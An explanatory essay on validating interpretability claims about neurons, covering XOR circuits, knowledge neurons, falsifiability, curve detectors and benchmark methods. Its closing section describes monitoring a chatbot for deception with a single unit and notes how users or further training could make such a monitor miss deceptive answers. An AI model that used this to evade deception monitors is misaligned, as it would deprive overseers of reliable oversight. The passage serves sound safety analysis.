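If we call neuron 1 "on" when its activation is above 0.5, it computes OR (at least one input is 1). With a cut-off of 1.5, it computes AND (both inputs are 1). Neuron 2 can also be either, depending on the cut-off. So we can say that neuron 1 is OR and neuron 2 is AND, or the reverse. In both cases the output is "OR but not AND", which is XOR. Both explanations fit every activation on every possible input, so collecting more activations would never show which is right.

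An intervention can help distinguish whether neuron 1 computes OR or AND. Suppose we set both inputs to 0 but force neuron 1 to 2, its value when both inputs are 1. If neuron 1 is OR, the output should now be 1, because OR is on and AND is off. If neuron 1 is AND, the output should stay at 0. The actual output is 6, which supports OR if we count any output above 0.5 as a 1.

Méloux and colleagues found that such interventions often leave several explanations standing. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on XOR, and searched for explanations in two ways:

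- Circuit first: they listed every possible circuit in the network, kept those that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and looked for all the ways to interpret the neurons as logic gates. There were 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.
- Algorithm first: they took two ways of computing XOR from logic gates and searched for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. To test a match, they transferred the value of a step from one run to another, in both the algorithm and the network, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network's neurons.

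The numbers grew quickly in larger networks. These are the medians for networks with two hidden layers, leaving out those in which the search found no explanation:

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Circuit-first explanations | Algorithm-first explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm-first explanation.

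These counts probably overstate how many different mechanisms there are. A perfect circuit and the same circuit with one harmless extra connection count as two. Two copies of the same algorithm in different neurons also count as two, although a redundant network might contain both. Still, the network passed a strict causal test for two different algorithms, so passing that test can't show which one it uses.

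Méloux and colleagues also looked for conditions that would reduce the number of explanations. When they trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the number fell significantly with each gate added up to four, probably because the network had less spare capacity. Beyond four gates there was no clear change. Adding noise to the training inputs gave fewer perfect circuits but more interpretations overall. Preferring the smallest circuit couldn't single out one explanation either, and they question whether an entirely different explanation should be rejected because it needs one more neuron.

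They suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must account for all of the network's internal states and give a causal reason for leaving out any component. This might rule out circuits that work in isolation but that the full network doesn't rely on. They did not test how many explanations would meet this standard.

One fair objection is that XOR is unusually easy to explain wrongly, because it has only four possible inputs and a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Language models handle far more varied inputs, and the experiments with several gates suggest that placing more demands on a network reduces the problem somewhat. Méloux and colleagues also tried a larger network, which told handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its final layers alone. But those layers had only three neurons each, so this is weak evidence about large models. Still,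 Méloux and colleagues seem right to argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

Another response is that explanations don't have to be unique. If two of them make the same correct predictions about what a network will do and how it will react to changes, an engineer can use either. This works well within the conditions tested. Outside them, the two explanations may predict different things, and the engineer won't know which to trust.

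### Do knowledge neurons store knowledge?

In the XOR experiments, it was clear what each explanation claimed. In real disputes this is often less clear, because researchers can agree that changing a neuron has an effect and still disagree about what the effect means. A good example is the dispute over *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021), which claimed that certain neurons in BERT express particular facts, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland.

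Damai Dai and colleagues gave BERT sentences with a missing word, like "The capital of Ireland is __", and scored how much each neuron contributed to the right answer. Saki Norouzi and colleagues later used the same kind of attribution score to find part-of-speech neurons. For each fact, Dai's team kept the neurons that scored high on most phrasings, which left about four out of 36,864.

Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. When Dai and colleagues chose neurons by activation alone, both changes were under 2%. They also tried to replace facts by subtracting the vector for the old answer from the neurons' output weights and adding eight times the vector for a new one. The new answer became BERT's top choice in 34% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons.

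The effects are real, but they are weaker evidence of stored facts than they seem. The score multiplies a neuron's normal activation by the answer's average sensitivity to it. This equals the change in the answer's probability as the neuron goes from zero to its normal value, so the score estimates the effect of ablating that neuron. Dai and colleagues chose the neurons whose removal should lower the probability most, so the drop they found after removing them was expected.

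A commenter made a similar point in a 2021 forum thread, also called *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, about an earlier version of the paper. The commenter thought that the method might be little more than a noisy search for neurons whose removal does damage, and that one would expect doubling to succeed with any neuron that has a large gradient on those prompts. The editing result also has a simple explanation, because adding the vector for "Rome" to the output weights of any active neuron should make "Rome" more likely, whatever the neuron normally does. Random neurons are again a weak control, because many will be nearly inactive on the prompt, so changing their output weights has little effect.

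Dai and colleagues have better evidence in the text that activates the neurons. In web text mentioning Ireland and Dublin, the examples that activated the neurons most stated that Dublin is the capital, while those that activated them least mentioned both places without saying so. But a neuron that helps predict capital cities in general could show the same pattern.

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested the claim by applying the same search to grammar. They used sentences in which BERT had to choose "this" or "that" before a singular noun and "these" or "those" before a plural one. The search found one neuron for the singular words and another for the plural. It found the plural neuron for every combination of a noun with "these" or "those".

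Setting the plural neuron to zero made words like "two", "both" and "several" less likely before plural nouns, even though the search had not used them. It also made "scattered" less likely, a word that does not require a plural noun ("scattered rioting" is correct) but occurs more often with one. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together more than it reflects a rule of grammar.

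Suppressing the neurons also rarely changed BERT's answer, flipping at most 5.2% of its grammatical choices. Probabilities can shift a lot without changing the answer. If the probability of "those" falls from 80% to 50% and that of "that" rises from 5% to 20%, BERT still chooses "those". Niu and colleagues take this to mean that the rest of the model still determines the final choice.

Niu and colleagues then examined ROME, a later method that edits MLP weights instead of activations. It nearly always changed the model's answer to the edited question, but the change didn't carry over to closely related sentences. After an edit that changed the capital of Canada from Ottawa to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed the original sentence with "Rome", but it still described Ottawa as the capital when the sentence began with "Ottawa". Another edit made it recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended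 a dentist for tooth pain. They argue that someone who knows a fact can state it in either direction and recognise it in other words, so they conclude that the edits change a pattern of word use rather than knowledge.

The grammar experiment shows that the search finds influential neurons for things other than facts, so finding a few influential neurons isn't evidence of a special store of facts. This doesn't refute Dai and colleagues on its own, because a network could store facts and grammar in the same kind of neuron. The failed edits are a more serious problem for their account. The model may store "the capital of Canada is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" separately, with the edit reaching only one of them. In that case no single place holds the fact, and a researcher who wanted to erase it would have to find every version.

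### What would refute the claim?

Part of this dispute could have been avoided by stating, alongside the original claim, what evidence would count against it. "These neurons store the fact" is less precise than it sounds, because it leaves open whether editing them should also change the answer when the question uses a synonym.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that the field relies too heavily on intuition and appealing pictures. One of their examples is methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its answer. Many of these methods produced almost the same highlights after researchers randomised the network's weights. The highlights looked sensible because they tended to follow the edges of objects, which people also notice.

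Pictures generated to activate a neuron can also mislead. If a neuron responds to random static, a method that searches for its ideal input may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images that activate the neuron most. Someone who trusted the picture would describe the neuron wrongly, and would discover the mistake only by comparing the picture with real inputs.

To show what they want instead, Leavitt and Morcos improve one hypothesis in stages:

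| Version | Claim | Main weakness or strength |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of how networks work | "Foundation" is too vague for any result to refute |
| Weak | If selectivity is important, networks should contain selective neurons | Testable, but such neurons could exist without being important |
| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, ablating selective neurons should lower accuracy | Names an experiment and a result that would refute it |
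| Strong | Ablating curve-selective neurons should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to their selectivity | Also says where the damage should occur and how it should vary |

An alternative to the strong version is that the network relies more on mixtures of neurons than on single neurons. If so, ablating a mixture that represents curves should do more damage than ablating single curve neurons. The experiment therefore compares two explanations instead of testing one against the possibility that ablation has no effect.

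Zhou and colleagues came close to such a test when they compared ablating single units with ablating random mixtures of units in their scene classifier. But they didn't choose the mixtures for selectivity, so their experiment didn't fairly test the rival explanation.

One objection is that strict hypotheses would discourage exploration, which is how researchers find most interesting units. Leavitt and Morcos accept intuition as a starting point and object only to treating it as a result. A harder problem is that a failed prediction doesn't always refute the main idea. If curve detectors are as redundant as the ten sentiment units in the earlier example, ablating one will do almost no damage. Researchers have to state how much redundancy their hypothesis allows, or supporters can use redundancy to explain away any negative result.

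A prediction also helps to choose between mechanisms only if they predict different results. In the made-up XOR network, both explanations correctly predicted the output for all four inputs, and only the forced activation distinguished them. Similarly, "this transistor is necessary for Donkey Kong" and "this transistor belongs to an adder" both predict that Donkey Kong will fail without the transistor. But if the transistor were specific to Donkey Kong, breaking it should not harm any other program, and running a short program that performs the right addition would show that it does.

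## What validation would justify trusting a finding about a unit?

How much evidence a finding needs depends on what it claims. Showing that a unit's activation correlates with dates takes less evidence than showing that a model uses the unit to write dates. The table lists seven tests, roughly from weakest to strongest, and the claim each supports if the unit has also passed the tests above it.

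| Test | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Write down the hypothesis before seeing the test data | None by itself, but it makes the later results count as tests |
| Check held-out data from the full range of activations | The unit's activation goes with the concept on data of this kind |
| Compare with a null network | Training produced the match |
| Try new inputs designed to break the description | The concept itself makes the unit fire |
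| Intervene, with a predicted direction and size | The unit affects the output in the stated way |
| Compare the weights with the claimed function | The unit carries out a particular step |
| Predict behaviour that played no part in forming the claim | The account holds beyond the cases that suggested it |

An analyst who claims only a correlation can stop after the null network. Someone who claims to know a unit's role needs all seven.

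### "This unit fires on dates"

A claim about a unit can change as it goes through the tests. In a hypothetical case, an analyst notices that the 20 top-activating examples of a neuron in a language model all contain dates.

Before testing whether the neuron responds to dates, the analyst has to define "date" and "responds". Here, a date is a day and a month, with or without a year, so "1776" and "Tuesday" don't count. The neuron "fires" when its activation is above 1. To pass, at least 70% of the tokens on which it fires must belong to dates, and it must fire on at least 60% of date tokens. Leavitt and Morcos call choices like these "researcher degrees of freedom". They are dangerous when researchers make them after seeing the results. Five cut-offs, three definitions of a date and four ways to choose the text give 60 possible analyses. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false positive,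 the chance of at least one would be about 95%.

The analyst then takes one token from each of a million new documents, sorts the tokens by activation and labels 200 from each band:

| Activation | Tokens | Dates among 200 labelled | Estimated dates in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 | 1,000 | 196 | 980 |
| 1 to 5 | 4,000 | 140 | 2,800 |
| 0 to 1 | 15,000 | 20 | 1,500 |
| 0 or below | 980,000 | 0 | 0 |

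The neuron fires on 5,000 tokens, and about 3,780 of them, or 76%, belong to dates. The strongest activations alone would have suggested 98%.

The zero in the last row doesn't rule out many missed dates. Finding no dates among 200 tokens is compatible with a rate of up to about 1.5%, which would be 14,700 dates, nearly three times as many as in the other bands combined. Labelling more inactive tokens would be slow, so the analyst collects 500 date tokens from new documents without looking at their activations. The neuron fires on 350 of them (70%), so it passes both parts of the test.

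For the null comparison, the analyst finds the best date neuron in each of 20 copies of the network with random weights, setting cut-offs so that each neuron fires equally often. The best of these reaches 31%. Some match is expected even with random weights, but 76% is far higher.

So far, "fires on dates" has held up. The analyst now writes inputs that should separate dates from similar things:

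| New inputs, 100 of each | Neuron fires on |
|---|---|
| A number and a month ("4 July") | 96 |
| The same sentences with another word for the month ("4 sheep") | 4 |
| "May" and "march" as verbs | 3 |
| Dates in digits ("2024-03-09") | 12 |
| Bible references ("John 3:16") | 88 |

Replacing only the month nearly always stops the neuron from firing, so the month is a cause of the firing and doesn't just appear in the same documents. But the description wrongly includes dates in digits, which mostly don't activate the neuron, and leaves out Bible references. A better description is "a number next to the name of a month or a book of the Bible". Because these results suggested the new description, the analyst has to test it on new inputs, such as other books of the Bible, and it passes.

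The next test is an intervention. The neuron's output weights raise the scores of year tokens by 0.05 for each unit of activation, and its activation on phrases like "on 4 July" averages 6. Ablating it should therefore lower those scores by 0.3. If the model normally gives a year a 60% probability of coming next, the odds are 1.5, and the ablation should reduce them to:

1.5 × e^(−0.3) = 1.11

The analyst writes down a predicted probability of about 53%, then runs 500 new prompts and gets 54%. Ablating any one of thirty other neurons with similar activations and equally large output weights changes the probability by less than one point. A much smaller drop would have suggested that later layers compensate for the ablation, and a rise would have meant that the neuron's overall effect is to suppress years.

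To find out how the neuron computes its activation, the analyst looks for the earlier units that drive it. Five drive it strongly: two for names of months, one for books of the Bible and two for small numbers. An activation calculated from these five alone accounts for 80% of the variance in the real one. This supports the claim that the neuron combines a name with a number, although many small connections remain unexplained.

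The account also predicts a mistake that nobody has looked for. The neuron should make the model more likely to predict a year after "John 3:16", where a year makes little sense. If its activation there is also 6, years should be about e^0.3, or 1.35, times as likely as after a similar reference that doesn't activate it, such as "Hamlet 3:2". The probability of a year might be 0.54% instead of 0.40%, for example, and ablating the neuron should remove the difference. A successful prediction would be good evidence, because the analyst didn't use this behaviour to form the claim. Gao and colleagues made this kind of prediction about when a model would close a list with the wrong number of brackets.

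### Ruling out rare exceptions

Some claims leave no room for exceptions, such as "this neuron never fires above 10 except on a month". No finite test can prove this, but it can limit how common the exceptions are. If exceptions occur at a rate p, the probability of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 0.05:

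(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. With 100 trials and no failures, the rate could still be 3%. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, an analyst needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If there is one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and ruling out the same rate takes about 47,000 trials.

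Collecting the trials is a lot of work for a rarely active neuron. The example neuron fires on 5,000 tokens in a million, so finding 30,000 tokens on which it fires would require about six million tokens of text, and someone would have to label those 30,000. The trials also have to be independent, so 30,000 tokens from 30 long documents wouldn't qualify. The bound applies only to the kind of data in the sample, so 30,000 clean trials on web pages wouldn't establish it for medical records or for text written to fool the neuron.

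### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

The fullest real example is probably still the work on curve detectors from 2020 and 2021. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, studied ten neurons in one early layer of InceptionV1. They thought that people who disagreed about such neurons were often disagreeing about different claims, so they separated four:

- Causality: curves make the neurons fire, and not something that tends to accompany curves.
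- Generality: the neurons respond to many kinds of curve.
- Purity: the neurons have no meaningful second function.
- Family: together, the neurons cover every orientation.

To test causality, they generated images that activated each neuron as strongly as possible. These images always showed curves, even when the procedure rewarded variety. Photographs were harder to interpret, because many of those that most activated neuron 379 showed clocks. The researchers therefore calculated how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed to its response, and found that it was responding to curves in the pictures, not to clocks as such.

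To test neuron 379's purity, Cammarata also looked at weaker activations. He took the same number of images from each band of activation and sorted more than 800 of them without seeing the activations. His categories were curves in the right orientation, imperfect curves, curves more than 45 degrees from that orientation, and unrelated images. Strong activations reliably came from images of curves, but many weak ones came from images he had labelled unrelated.

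How much this matters depends on whether weak responses count as much as strong ones. The neuron fired in about 11% of cases, nearly always weakly, so weak responses dominate any simple count. The researchers instead weighted each level of activation by both its size and its frequency. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total activation. They attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire.

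Some of the labels were probably wrong. After hundreds of pictures, Cammarata began to see afterimages and couldn't tell whether a faint curve was there. The researchers identified the curves he had missed using a visualisation based on the neuron's own inputs, but that visualisation may tend to show curves whenever the neuron fires, so it isn't an independent check. Labels from a second person looking at the original pictures would have been better evidence.

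To test generality, the researchers drew their own curves. The best drawings activated neurons up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs, and colour and shading made little difference. They also drew sharp angles to check whether the neurons responded to any shape with the right orientation. An angle produced some response when one of its sides lined up with the preferred curve, but the response grew as they rounded the corner. The drawings also revealed a weakness, because barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

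The family claim turned out to be incomplete. The ten neurons left gaps between their preferred orientations, which the researchers partly explained by other neurons that respond to two orientations at once. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers and found more curve detectors that fill gaps. Even a very careful study of single neurons had missed these detectors, which don't line up with individual neurons.

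The last line of evidence was the hand-written version in *Curve Circuits*, where a small program filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, building up to artificial curve detectors. This is a demanding test because every connection needs a number, so people can't leave out the parts they don't understand, as they could when describing the circuit in words. The match was only approximate, and Olah and colleagues acknowledge that the originals also have many smaller weights whose role they don't know.

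Olah and colleagues also say that their evidence doesn't exclude a rare second stimulus. By the 3/n rule, even if all 800 of Cammarata's images had been clear curves, a second stimulus could have accounted for about 0.4% of cases like those he sampled. *Curve Detectors* also reports no comparison with a randomised network, which would have been easy to run.

The researchers expected the curve family to take a week to study, but it took months. They say they understood the basics at first glance, as they do with most neuron families. Most of the time therefore went into confirming that first impression and finding where it stopped being right.

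### Is there an equivalent for a language model?

No one seems to have validated a group of neurons in an ordinary language model as thoroughly as the curve detectors. Text has no simple equivalent of rotating a curve by five degrees, and a neuron in the middle of a language model depends on many layers of attention, while the curve detectors are only a few layers from the pixels. Large-scale work on language models also tends to focus on strong activations, whereas most of the difficulty with the curve detectors lay in their weak activations. For example, Shilov and colleagues say that Tigges and colleagues' descriptions predict and simulate strong activations.

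Feucht and colleagues' account of addition in Llama-3.1-8B comes closest, because it combines tuning curves, ablations and a partial explanation of the weights. It still lacks a test with hand-written neurons. Someone could calculate weights for 28 artificial neurons from the formula for adding angles, replace the real neurons with them and measure how much of the accuracy lost in the ablation returns. If little accuracy returned, the explanation would be missing something important.

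*Tracr* (2023), which introduces a tool that compiles readable programs into transformer weights, suggests a general version of this test. Researchers could replace parts of a trained model with compiled parts to measure how well they understand the originals. The tool's main use, however, is to test the methods themselves.

### Testing methods on known answers

Neurons in an ordinary network don't come with known correct descriptions, so one way to check a method's descriptions is to compare them with ones people write. MILAN, an earlier method, scored automatic descriptions by how close they were to those paid workers had written from each neuron's top-activating examples. Oikarinen and colleagues consider this unreliable because many neurons may have no single correct description. Some are polysemantic, and others respond to graphical patterns that are hard to put into words. The workers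 also saw only the top-activating examples, so they could all make the same mistake.

The output neurons of a classifier are a better source of known answers. Training pushes the "goldfish" output to be high for pictures labelled as goldfish and low for the rest, so a method that describes it as "orange" has made an error. Oikarinen and colleagues used such neurons to compare scoring formulas. But output neurons are unusually easy to describe, because each is trained to detect one class that people named in advance. A method that succeeds on them could still fail on hidden neurons, which have no single role or preset name. The class name is also a slightly idealised description of an output neuron, because if a classifier mistakes carrots for goldfish, its goldfish neuron fires on carrots too.

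Compiled networks provide known answers for hidden layers too. A researcher writes a program in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer, and Tracr converts the program into weights that carry it out. If the program counts how often the letter "x" has appeared, the researcher knows which part of the network marks each "x" and which part does the counting. The researcher can therefore count a method's errors, which isn't possible for an ordinary language model. For example, if the program uses six components and a method reports eight, including five of those six, then three of its reported components are wrong and it has missed one.

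Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) assembled 121 such programs with their compiled weights in *TracrBench*. They had hoped language models would write most of them, but GPT-4-turbo got only 57 of 101 test programs right, even with 20 examples in the prompt and five attempts at each. People had to write the others. By the 3/n rule, a method that succeeded on all 121 networks could still fail on about 2.5% of similar ones.

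The larger problem is that trained networks aren't similar to compiled ones. *Tracr* lists expressivity, efficiency and realism as limitations, and says nobody is ever likely to compile a full language model this way. A compiled network contains only what its program needs, and Tracr gives each variable its own directions. A trained network can have redundant copies, overlapping features and neurons left over from early training, and these cause most of the difficulties described in earlier sections.

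Researchers can make the test more realistic by training a network to contain a known circuit. They assign each step of a known program to a part of an ordinary network, then repeatedly copy that part's activation from a run on one input into a run on another. Training adjusts the weights until the network's answer matches the one the program would give if the same step had been swapped. Trained weights can be messier than compiled ones, but the circuit is still small and its designers chose it.

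These benchmarks are therefore more useful for rejecting methods than for approving them. If a method can't find a six-part circuit in a small network that contains almost nothing else, there is little reason to trust it on a language model. A method that does find the circuit still might not handle redundancy and superposition. Failures also need careful interpretation, since a method designed for the activations of trained networks might fail on compiled ones because their activations look different.

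### Four scores and their average

Another approach is to measure several properties of a unit and combine them. Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, did this for ten neurons in a late layer of the image and caption model CLIP. Each neuron got four scores between 0 and 1:

- Selectivity estimates the probability that a picture of the concept activates the neuron more than another picture does.
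- Causal effect measures how far the model's final representation of a picture moves when the neuron is silenced or doubled. If the average shift is d, as a share of the representation's length, the score is 1 − e^(−d).
- Robustness compares the neuron's activation on clean pictures with its activation on noisy, scrambled and adversarially altered ones that people can still recognise.
- Human agreement is the share of pictures that strongly activate the neuron, including artificial ones generated for it, in which people recognise the concept.

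The overall score is the plain average. Five of the ten neurons show how it behaves:

| Concept | Selectivity | Causal effect | Robustness | Human agreement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 1.000 | 0.216 | 0.377 | 0.871 | 0.616 |
| Donald Trump | 1.000 | 0.279 | 0.239 | 0.613 | 0.533 |
| Sailboat | 1.000 | 0.136 | 0.161 | 0.834 | 0.533 |
| Arabic alphabet | 1.000 | 0.207 | 0.478 | 0.252 | 0.484 |
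| Puppies | 1.000 | 0.198 | 0.040 | 0.204 | 0.361 |

All ten neurons have almost perfect selectivity, partly because Bocini chose them for it, but their other scores differ a great deal. For example, the puppy neuron's activation changes drastically on altered pictures that people still recognise, which measuring selectivity on clean pictures would not reveal.

Averaging discards much of this. The Trump and sailboat neurons tie at 0.533, although the first has twice the causal effect and the second has much higher human agreement. Selectivity adds 0.25 to every neuron's average, so it can't separate them. The other scores are on different scales. A single neuron would have to move the representation by 69% of its length to score 0.5 for causal effect, and none of the ten scores above 0.31, while human agreement ranges from 0.20 to 0.87. As a result, the average mostly follows human agreement,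 with a correlation of 0.86 across the ten neurons.

Causal effect and robustness were also negatively correlated (rank correlation −0.76), so averaging them partly cancels both. The average of the three measures other than human agreement had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with human agreement, which was not significant (p = 0.35). There is only weak support for the composite in Bocini's observation that this average explained about 20 percentage points more of the variance in human agreement than selectivity did. Selectivity hardly varied, and with ten neurons, even assigning each a random number would explain 11% of the variance on average.

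Another problem with the causal score is that it measures the size of a change but not its direction. The Arabic neuron's score of 0.207 means that silencing or doubling the neuron moved the representation by about 23% of its length, but that move could have been away from "Arabic text" or towards anything else. (This neuron has "zero causality" according to the table's caption, but 0.207 is above the average for the ten.) An intervention supports a claim about a neuron's function only if the analyst predicts what should change.

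Bocini calls the average an operational summary and recommends reporting the four scores next to it. Dropping the average would be safer, because it lets a high score on one property offset a low score on another. A claim that a unit detects fire and that the model uses it to recognise fire is false if either half is false. An analyst could instead set a minimum score for each property that the claim depends on. Human agreement might not be one of these properties, since a neuron can do something real and important that people find hard to name.

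### How much validation a use needs

For exploration, a quick look is often enough. A researcher looking for interesting neurons loses a few hours if a description is wrong, and will often discover the error in the next experiment. Requiring the full set of tests would also make exploration impossible. If testing ten neurons took three months, testing all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B would take more than 11,000 years. The researcher only has to present the description as a hypothesis, so that nobody else relies on it as a finding.

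Safety uses are different because people act on the claim and may not find out that it was wrong. Bocini suggests using his four scores as a checklist before relying on a unit for safety. They are a reasonable start, but average scores on ordinary inputs are weak evidence about rare failures.

Suppose a developer wants to monitor a chatbot with a unit that seems to fire whenever the model is about to deceive a user. To show that the unit misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 deceptive answers, the developer would need to test it on about 30,000 answers known to be deceptive and find that it fires on every one. If the developer tested only 200 and the unit missed none, its true miss rate could still be 1.5%.

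Even 30,000 trials would cover only the kinds of deception in the sample. Users may search for prompts that the monitor misses, and further training could change the model so that the unit no longer fires. The curve detectors responded very differently to drawings that people could barely tell apart, so a unit can pass tests on typical inputs and still be easy to evade. The developer also needs people to try to make the unit fail, and has to repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

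A developer who wants to remove a dangerous ability by ablating a unit needs evidence that the ability is gone under every phrasing a determined user might try. Whether the unit's description is exactly right doesn't matter much. If other units carry the same information, the ablation could pass a simple test and leave the ability almost intact.
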